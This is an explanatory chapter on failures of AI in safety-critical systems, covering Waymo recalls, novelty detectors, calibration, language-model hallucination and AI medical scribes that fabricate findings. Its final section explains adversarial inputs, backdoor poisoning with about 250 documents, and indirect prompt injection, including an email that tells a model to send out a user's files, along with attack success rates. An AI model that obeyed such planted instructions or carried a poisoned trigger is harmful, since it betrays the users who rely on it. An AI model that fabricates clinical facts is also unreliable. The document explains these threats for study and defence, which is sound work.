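US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. It described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.

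Waymo's cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the path while the stop arm was still out. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

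The unfamiliar inputs in this case may have come from inside the car. The yielding features had worked acceptably with one pattern of predictions, and the new release gave them another. The filing does not mention training data, but stopped school buses are common on American roads, so the scene itself was probably not new to the system. If this reading is right, a change to one component can give the component next to it unfamiliar inputs even when the street outside stays the same.

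The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that prioritised staying put over clearing the way. It reported 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents. NHTSA official Topka cited them in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times children were boarding, as the district wanted. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have had the update.

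That explanation can't cover an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was uncertain and asked Waymo's remote assistance staff whether this was a school bus with active signals, as a careful designer would want. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it.

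In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true. The query should show whether the later incidents had the same cause as the original ones or a different cause, as the January incident did.

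### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

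So many signals were dark at once that, at around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume. Staff answered more slowly, and some cars stood waiting at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of those stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

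The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), gives a harsher account in its summary of a city hearing. It reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to be Waymo's count of stops mistaken for a count of cars. Its figure of at least 63 retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentages. It also reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, which Waymo's filing omits. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

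The designers had foreseen that a car might meet a dark traffic signal, but the system for requesting confirmation was designed for only a few cars needing help at any moment. In the blackout, many needed it at once. Waymo says it set up these requests during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Human taxi drivers also find dark signals difficult, but they don't all depend on the same office for answers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them.

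### Why a detector for unfamiliar conditions also errs

One way to reduce errors in unfamiliar conditions is to detect those conditions and make the system stop, slow down or ask for help. Detection is easy in much conventional software because, for example, a program that expects an altitude between 0 and 50,000 feet can reject any other number. But no one can write down the boundary of what a learned component handles well, so developers usually need another learned component to estimate it.

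The National Academies distinguish two such detectors. An operating-domain detector checks whether the system is in the conditions its designers intended. For a driving system limited to freeways in daylight and good weather, satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but recognising fog might require computer vision, which makes mistakes. A novelty detector checks whether an input differs from everything in the training data, which can happen well inside the operating domain.

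A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and a novelty detector typically raises an alarm if that list is far from the lists for known objects. But a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. Suppose every lorry in the training pictures carries its load within its own width. The network can tell lorries from cars without representing how far a load sticks out sideways, so it may give a lorry with pipes jutting into the next lane nearly the same numbers as an ordinary lorry. The detector would then raise no alarm, because the numbers don't capture the feature that makes the lorry dangerous.

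Measuring how often a novelty detector fails is harder still. Testing on held-out examples gives a sound error rate only if those examples are a fair sample of what the component will encounter. For a novelty detector, that sample would have to come from things nobody has encountered yet. Engineers can hide some known objects from the training process and see whether the detector flags them, as the National Academies recommend. But a detector that flags 99 per cent of the hidden objects will flag 99 per cent of future novelties only if those resemble the hidden ones, and no one can check that before deployment. In Finding 3-7, the committee applies the same reasoning to operating-domain detectors but considers the problem more manageable, because independent teams can each collect examples of conditions outside the domain.

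False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of novel inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones, and one input in 10,000 is novel. By the same arithmetic as for the sepsis alarm, about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A car that braked at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, so developers have to either raise the threshold and miss more novel inputs or choose a milder response. The National Academies favour responses that also gather information. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down as it approaches, which may give the camera a better view.

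A system can also detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mile an hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction doesn't depend on the car recognising deep water, but it also keeps cars off those roads on many days when they are dry.

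In some conditions, the sensors may give the detector little useful information. On 20 June 2026, a driverless car from Zoox, another robotaxi company, came upon a fire that no one had cordoned off with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says heavy smoke obscured the scene. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and reversed out under remote guidance.

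### Whether more data removes the problem

Many developers would reply that larger and more varied training data will remove these errors, and there is good evidence that it helps. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a vision model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Models trained on the standard ImageNet photographs lose much of their accuracy when the test pictures come from a different source or are sketches. CLIP reduced that loss by up to 75 per cent.

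*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) examines whether CLIP copes well with sketches and paintings because its internet-sized training collection already contains plenty of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed such pictures from a large collection, trained CLIP models on the remaining natural photographs, and tested them on artistic renderings. The models did much worse, which shows that a significant part of CLIP's apparent ability to cope with new kinds of picture came from having had similar pictures in training.

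The two results are compatible. Large data collections reduce distribution shift mainly by covering more conditions, which helps when a system operates in those conditions. For a critical system, the conditions still missing matter most. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual road situation, each of which arises on average once in 100 million miles. After a fleet has driven 100 million miles, about 370 of them would still never have occurred, and the fleet would encounter one of these roughly every 270,000 miles. Another 100 million miles would reduce the number to about 135. More data would still help, but the fleet would continue to encounter new situations, and a single example of each may not be enough to learn from.

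Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, but in 2026 they still had trouble with freeway construction zones. These zones are common, but crews arrange the cones, signs and lights differently each time. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times in April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. More pictures of construction zones would directly address only the failure to recognise them.

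Waymo paused its freeway rides and made corrections, but the problem came back. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after three of them entered an active closure on US Route 101. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo says the recent encounters on that road involved no injuries or collisions. The incidents show that a company with an exceptional amount of data did not remove a known weakness after six months of attention to it. They don't measure the cars' overall safety, which depends on their crash record across all driving.

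The National Academies do not expect more data alone to solve the problem, so they propose that designers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain, and set a required accuracy for each based on the harm an error could do. The team then collects data for each scenario, however rare it is, until the component meets its target there. This would stop training from raising average accuracy by lowering accuracy on rare cases. It works only for scenarios someone has listed. For anything else, the system still relies on a novelty detector whose error rate nobody could measure in advance.

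## Wrong outputs that look right

When a novelty detector misses an unfamiliar input, the AI component still produces an answer in its usual format. If that answer is wrong, it is a silent error, because no alarm, crash or error message accompanies it. A crash is often less dangerous, because the rest of the system can respond to it. For example, a timer can apply a train's brakes if the software that reads railway signals stops running, but it won't stop the train if the software keeps running and reports green for a red signal.

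Conventional software also makes silent errors, as when the 737 MAX's flight control computer accepted a false angle-of-attack reading, but its errors are generally easier to catch and trace. A range check, such as one on altitude, catches many wrong values in conventional software, but it can't catch an image classifier's typical mistake, which is a permitted value such as "bicycle" for a pedestrian. A language model's false sentence can be as grammatical and specific as a true one. Conventional errors also tend to recur when engineers repeat the input, which helps them find the cause, whereas a language model given the same input again may produce a different error or none.

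*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes such an error in software for several Taiwanese hospitals. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. A check that rejects impossible temperatures would miss a plausible one. The developers tightened the model's instructions and required nurses to confirm each note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

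### What a confidence figure has to mean

Many AI components attach a confidence figure to each output, and designers use it to decide which outputs a person should check. Calibration is the match between a component's stated confidence and how often it is right. A component is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(output is correct | stated confidence is p) = p

Of 1,000 outputs given at 99 per cent confidence, 10 should therefore be wrong. The National Academies apply the same definition to more complex outputs. If a component predicts with 99 per cent confidence that a pedestrian will go to one of a set of places next, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99 per cent of the time.

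Suppose a hospital's software reads 1,200 scans and sends any reading with less than 95 per cent confidence to a radiologist. The radiologist gets 200 scans, and the other 1,000, all at 99 per cent confidence, go straight into patients' records. The hospital has accepted that 10 of those will be wrong. If the software is overconfident, 50 might be wrong, five times as many as planned. Lowering the threshold would not help, and raising it above 99 per cent would send the radiologist every scan. The radiologist would not notice the problem, because the extra errors are all in scans that no one checks. To detect it, the hospital has to check a random sample of the confident readings. In a sample of 100, it should expect about five errors instead of one.

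A component can be well calibrated without being useful. In the Michigan study of the Epic sepsis model, sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of hospital stays. A model that gave every patient a 7 per cent risk would have been calibrated, but it would not have helped a nurse decide whom to visit. An average error rate can also hide a group of cases with a much higher rate. For example, 900 of the 1,000 confident readings might come from one scanner and include one error, while the other 100 come from a second scanner and include nine. The overall error rate would be 1 per cent, but the rate for the second scanner's patients would be 9 per cent.

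Engineers can correct a confidence scale by comparing it with known answers. The National Academies report that this takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble what the component will process in use. Distribution shift can therefore make the outputs worse and the confidence figures wrong at the same time.

### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

Nearly every sentence in a language model's training text follows the same rules of grammar, but a particular fact may appear once or not at all. So the model learns to write fluently far more reliably than it learns individual facts. Developers call the plausible falsehoods that result hallucinations. In medical studies, the word usually means statements that the source, such as a recorded consultation, doesn't support.

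Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical explanation. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their account of how such errors begin compares writing a statement with a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in this imagined task come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

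rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to errors in what the model writes. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true one, the model gives too little probability to something in the training text. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing share must go to other statements. When δ is small, little of it can go to statements above the threshold. If errors greatly outnumber valid statements, the valid statements below the threshold can't hold much either,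 so most of the missing share must go to false statements.

The effect can be very large for facts such as birthdays. A person's name gives no clue to the date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, a classifier can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. The formula then implies that nearly all the dates the model writes for those people will be wrong.

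Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model's expected error rate on birthday facts is at least 20 per cent.

This applies to a base model, one that has only learned to imitate text. Developers then train it further to be helpful and accurate, which removes some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that many survive because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine were graded this way and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining.

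One proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model's confidence is 80 per cent, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. If its confidence is 95 per cent, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

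### Objections to the scoring argument

The theorem applies to models that imitate text closely enough to be calibrated, so it does not show that all language models must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, they point out, could avoid it by replying "I don't know" to every other question. Later training can also change a model's calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and worse calibration after it.

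Why falsehoods survive later training is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate their effects by experiment. They also did not train a model under the revised scoring to see whether it fabricated less. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point. Open questions can therefore leave an incentive to guess so small that a small penalty elsewhere in training could outweigh it.

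Scoring may be only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train reward models, which they then use to train the language model, so the preference carries over. Revising the public tests would not remove that influence.

In critical systems, a model often summarises a source it has been given. How often a fact appears in the training text has little bearing on whether a doctor examined a patient this morning, so the point about scoring seems to fit this case better. A note template with an "examination" heading resembles a test question, and a model that has learned to fill gaps may fill this one. This is a plausible reading of the clinical evidence, but no one has established it as the cause.

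### Invented passages in transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provided an early measurement of such errors in speech transcription. The researchers tested OpenAI's Whisper model on 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed the recordings in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for added text that differed between the two runs. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added text about egg wash.

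A manual review confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 per cent contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a false health condition or a link to a website. Invented text appeared for 1.7 per cent of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of the others. Recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise were more likely to produce invented text, and people with aphasia pause more.

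By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text in only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show whether the other services invented text in recordings that Whisper handled correctly.

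Later tests used audio with no speech, so any text in the transcript was invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9 per cent for the same version on a different collection. They cut this to 27.3 per cent by adjusting the network's internal values, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports that several other companies' recognisers wrote text for over 25 per cent of noise-only files, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI. These rates are far above 1.4 per cent because the recordings contain nothing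 to transcribe, and they vary greatly with the noise used.

### Fabricated and missing facts in clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations came from existing collections, including one in which actors played the patients, and the researchers wrote 40. An AI model searched the notes and found 5,898 possible errors that it judged important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings represented perhaps 265 distinct errors, and 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one.

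Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as an examination finding. Another note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient was taking, with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who later read the note might wrongly withhold it.

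Some of the errors might not occur in a hospital. The scribes had no access to patient records and often invented a name or sex when a recording left it out. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 per cent.

The count also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a sample of the candidate errors, it confirmed 9.3 per cent under strict instructions and 79.0 per cent under lenient ones. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, depending on the standard. Two doctors checked separate samples of the confirmed findings and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. Either the strict count is too low or doctors tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged, and the samples are not enough to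 tell which.

In an earlier study by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 50 doctors did all the checking. They reviewed 450 notes that a language model had written from 25 consultations under 18 set-ups. The consultation did not support 1.47 per cent of the sentences in the notes. This rate seems far lower than one note in three because it counts sentences rather than notes. Each note had about 29 sentences, so there were about 42 unsupported sentences per 100 notes. Nineteen of those 42 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

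Omissions were more common. The notes left out 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the consultations, and the doctors classed about a sixth of these omissions, or 64 per 100 notes, as major. Omissions are especially hard to notice because a reader has to remember or replay the consultation to find them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study of the three scribes, found that AI checkers did little better than chance at spotting them. The method used by Fox and colleagues may have missed many omissions, which made up 23 per cent of its findings, against 54 to 86 per cent in audits by human reviewers.

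Asgari and colleagues also tested changes to the model's instructions. One revision told it, among other things, to write "unknown" where the consultation lacked information. Major fabrications fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10, in 25 notes each time. When another change had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25. The counts are small, but they show why developers need to measure the effect of each change, even one that seems sensible.

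Doctors make mistakes in notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions on average. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes for the same consultations. It therefore makes sense to compare AI notes with the notes doctors would otherwise have written. On the vendor's figures, hallucinations were 11 percentage points more common in the AI notes, a much smaller gap than the 31 points in a comparison with perfect notes.

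Officials have found similar errors in approved products. Ontario's health ministry and health agency tested scribes from 20 vendors, and the province's auditor general published the results in 2026. All 20 had at least one problem, more than half recorded wrong medical information, and 45 per cent fabricated content, according to a summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. Will Falk, a health-care consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests covered scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The age of the tests is a fair criticism, but Fox and colleagues found such errors in notes they generated in June and August 2026. Review helps only if the clinician notices the error, and a busy reader has little reason to question a fluent, plausible sentence.

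### Letting a system abstain

A component that can decline to answer turns some silent errors into visible gaps. The simplest method is to withhold answers below a confidence threshold, which works only as well as the confidence scores are calibrated. Another is to ask the same question several times and accept the answer only if it stays the same. This would have exposed the birthday guess, because the model gave three different dates, just as differences between runs exposed text that Whisper had made up. An error that the model repeats every time would still get through.

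Abstaining also needs a safe alternative. An AI scribe can leave the allergy field blank for the doctor to complete, but a car at speed can't wait for a person to decide its next movement. If many cases are uncertain at once, the people who handle them may fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did in the San Francisco power cut.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives abstention a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the component returns a set of answers, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For the hospital's scans, it could work as follows:

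1. Engineers collect 999 scans with known diagnoses that they did not use in training.
2. For each scan, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the component gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the correct diagnosis looked unlikely to the component.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 99 per cent guarantee, they take the 990th as the cut-off.
4. For a new scan, the software returns every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off.

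The guarantee follows from counting. If the new scan is the same kind of case as the other 999, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions in the sorted list. It has a 99 per cent chance of falling in the first 990, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. In general, with n known cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds even if the component is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor component returns larger sets.

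The hospital could accept a reading when the set contains exactly one diagnosis and send every other scan to a radiologist. But the guarantee covers all scans together, and the error rate among the accepted ones can be higher. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 600 contain a single diagnosis and 10 miss the right diagnosis. If all 10 misses are among the 600, the error rate for accepted readings is 1.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent overall. The guarantee can also hold across all scanners while one scanner has a higher error rate, just as average calibration can hide a poorly calibrated scanner. Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for each scanner if they have enough known cases from each.

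The guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 scans, old and new, would be equally probable in any order. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same population. If the known scans come from last year's patients and the new one from a different hospital, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in every position, and the argument fails. Distribution shift therefore undermines conformal prediction as well. The software will still label its sets 99 per cent, and the hospital will learn that they are wrong only by checking them against later diagnoses.

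Language models need an extra step because there are too many possible notes to list. Developers can split a note into separate claims, score each one, and have the software delete those that score below a cut-off set using known cases. This can limit how often a note contains a fabrication, if the known cases resemble the new ones and people have correctly judged the claims in the known cases. But deleting doubtful claims also removes true ones, so a stricter cut-off leads to fewer fabrications but more omissions.

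The method also needs more cases with known answers as the allowed error rate falls. With 999 scans, the lowest error rate it can usefully guarantee is one in a thousand. For anything lower, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the software has to return every possible diagnosis. A guarantee of one error in a billion would need about a billion such cases.

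## Errors an attacker can cause

The error rates in the previous sections describe inputs that arrive by chance, such as the next patient's scan. An attacker can instead cause errors on purpose, in three main ways. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model get it wrong. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data developers will use to train a model. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model will read, so that the model carries out the attacker's wishes instead of the user's.

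### Altered inputs

An adversarial picture, which an attacker has altered to cause a classification error, can look unchanged to a person. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is high enough. The values run from 0 to 1, so changing each of them by 0.03 is hard to see. If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.17. If an attacker picks the direction of every change to lower the total, the effects add up and the total falls by 9.2. Small changes can accumulate in a similar way in a neural network, although it is more complicated than one sum.

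For a model f, a picture x and its correct label y, there are therefore two error rates:

average-case error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

worst-case error = P(at least one permitted change δ gives f(x + δ) ≠ y)

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the worst-case error. The public ranking in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* estimates it by running a standard set of attacks on small photographs in ten categories. In its main test, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range. In the 2020 ranking, a network with ordinary training classified 94.78 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.00 per cent. An attacker could make it misclassify every picture, which could not be inferred from its average-case error of about 5 per cent.

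The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures and train the network to label them correctly. The best model in 2020 reached a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent. In 2025 the National Academies reported that researchers had not got much beyond 70 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28 per cent for the most robust model, which still leaves about one picture in four open to attack.

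Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures in the main test. Under attack, the robust models classified about 53 per cent of pictures correctly. If an ordinary network would get all the attacked pictures wrong, adversarial training reduces total errors only when more than about one picture in eight is an attack. A designer might still choose it for a system that seldom faces attacks, because an attacker can select the errors that do the most harm.

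Even 75 per cent may be too optimistic, since a stronger attack could succeed where the standard set failed. The figure also covers only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the same ranking with several kinds and reports finding failures that a single kind had missed. Another kind of change is a sticker on a road sign, which alters a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged. Several groups have shown that stickers can make vision systems misread real objects. Mathematical methods can guarantee that no change within a fixed limit will alter a model's answer, but the National Academies caution that the methods cover narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks.

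### Corrupted training data

A poisoned model can have a backdoor, meaning that it works normally until it receives a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase. Language models are vulnerable to backdoors because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few,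 but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave existing models further training to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger made the model comply, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

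Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. In related experiments, even a phrase that resembled the trigger usually had no effect. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

It is unclear from the experiments how dangerous this is in practice. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. An attacker would also have to get the documents past whatever filters the developer uses. But developers can no longer assume that a large amount of clean text will make poisoned documents harmless, and a hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot search the training text for them.

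### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives one sequence of text containing its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it has to read. If an email contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, a model asked only to summarise the email may try to send them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this an indirect attack. In a direct attack, users themselves try to override the developer's rules. Indirect attacks are especially relevant to critical systems because the attacker needs no account on the system, and the user may do nothing wrong. For example, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025 and that could leak data without any action by the user.

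Models vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes independent safety tests, including one for indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in December 2026, attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3 per cent of cases, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

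Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A hospital or utility that wants to keep sensitive data on its own computers may have to use an open-weight model, even though it is likely to be more vulnerable.

An attacker can usually try again, so the number of attempts matters. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Measured rates for three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus can be compared with this formula. The rates come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

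| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because attacks always fail in some test scenarios and succeed easily in others. An organisation cannot tell from the average which kind its own system resembles. Success rates also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a tightly limited coding task. When it operated a screen, attackers got through 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards switched on.

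Newer models have improved quickly. In OpenAI's own tests, its earlier model resisted indirect attacks in 96.23 per cent of queries and GPT-6 Astra in 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra. Schneier quotes Anthropic's figure of 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so results from different developers' documents cannot be safely compared, even when both used Gray Swan's attacks.

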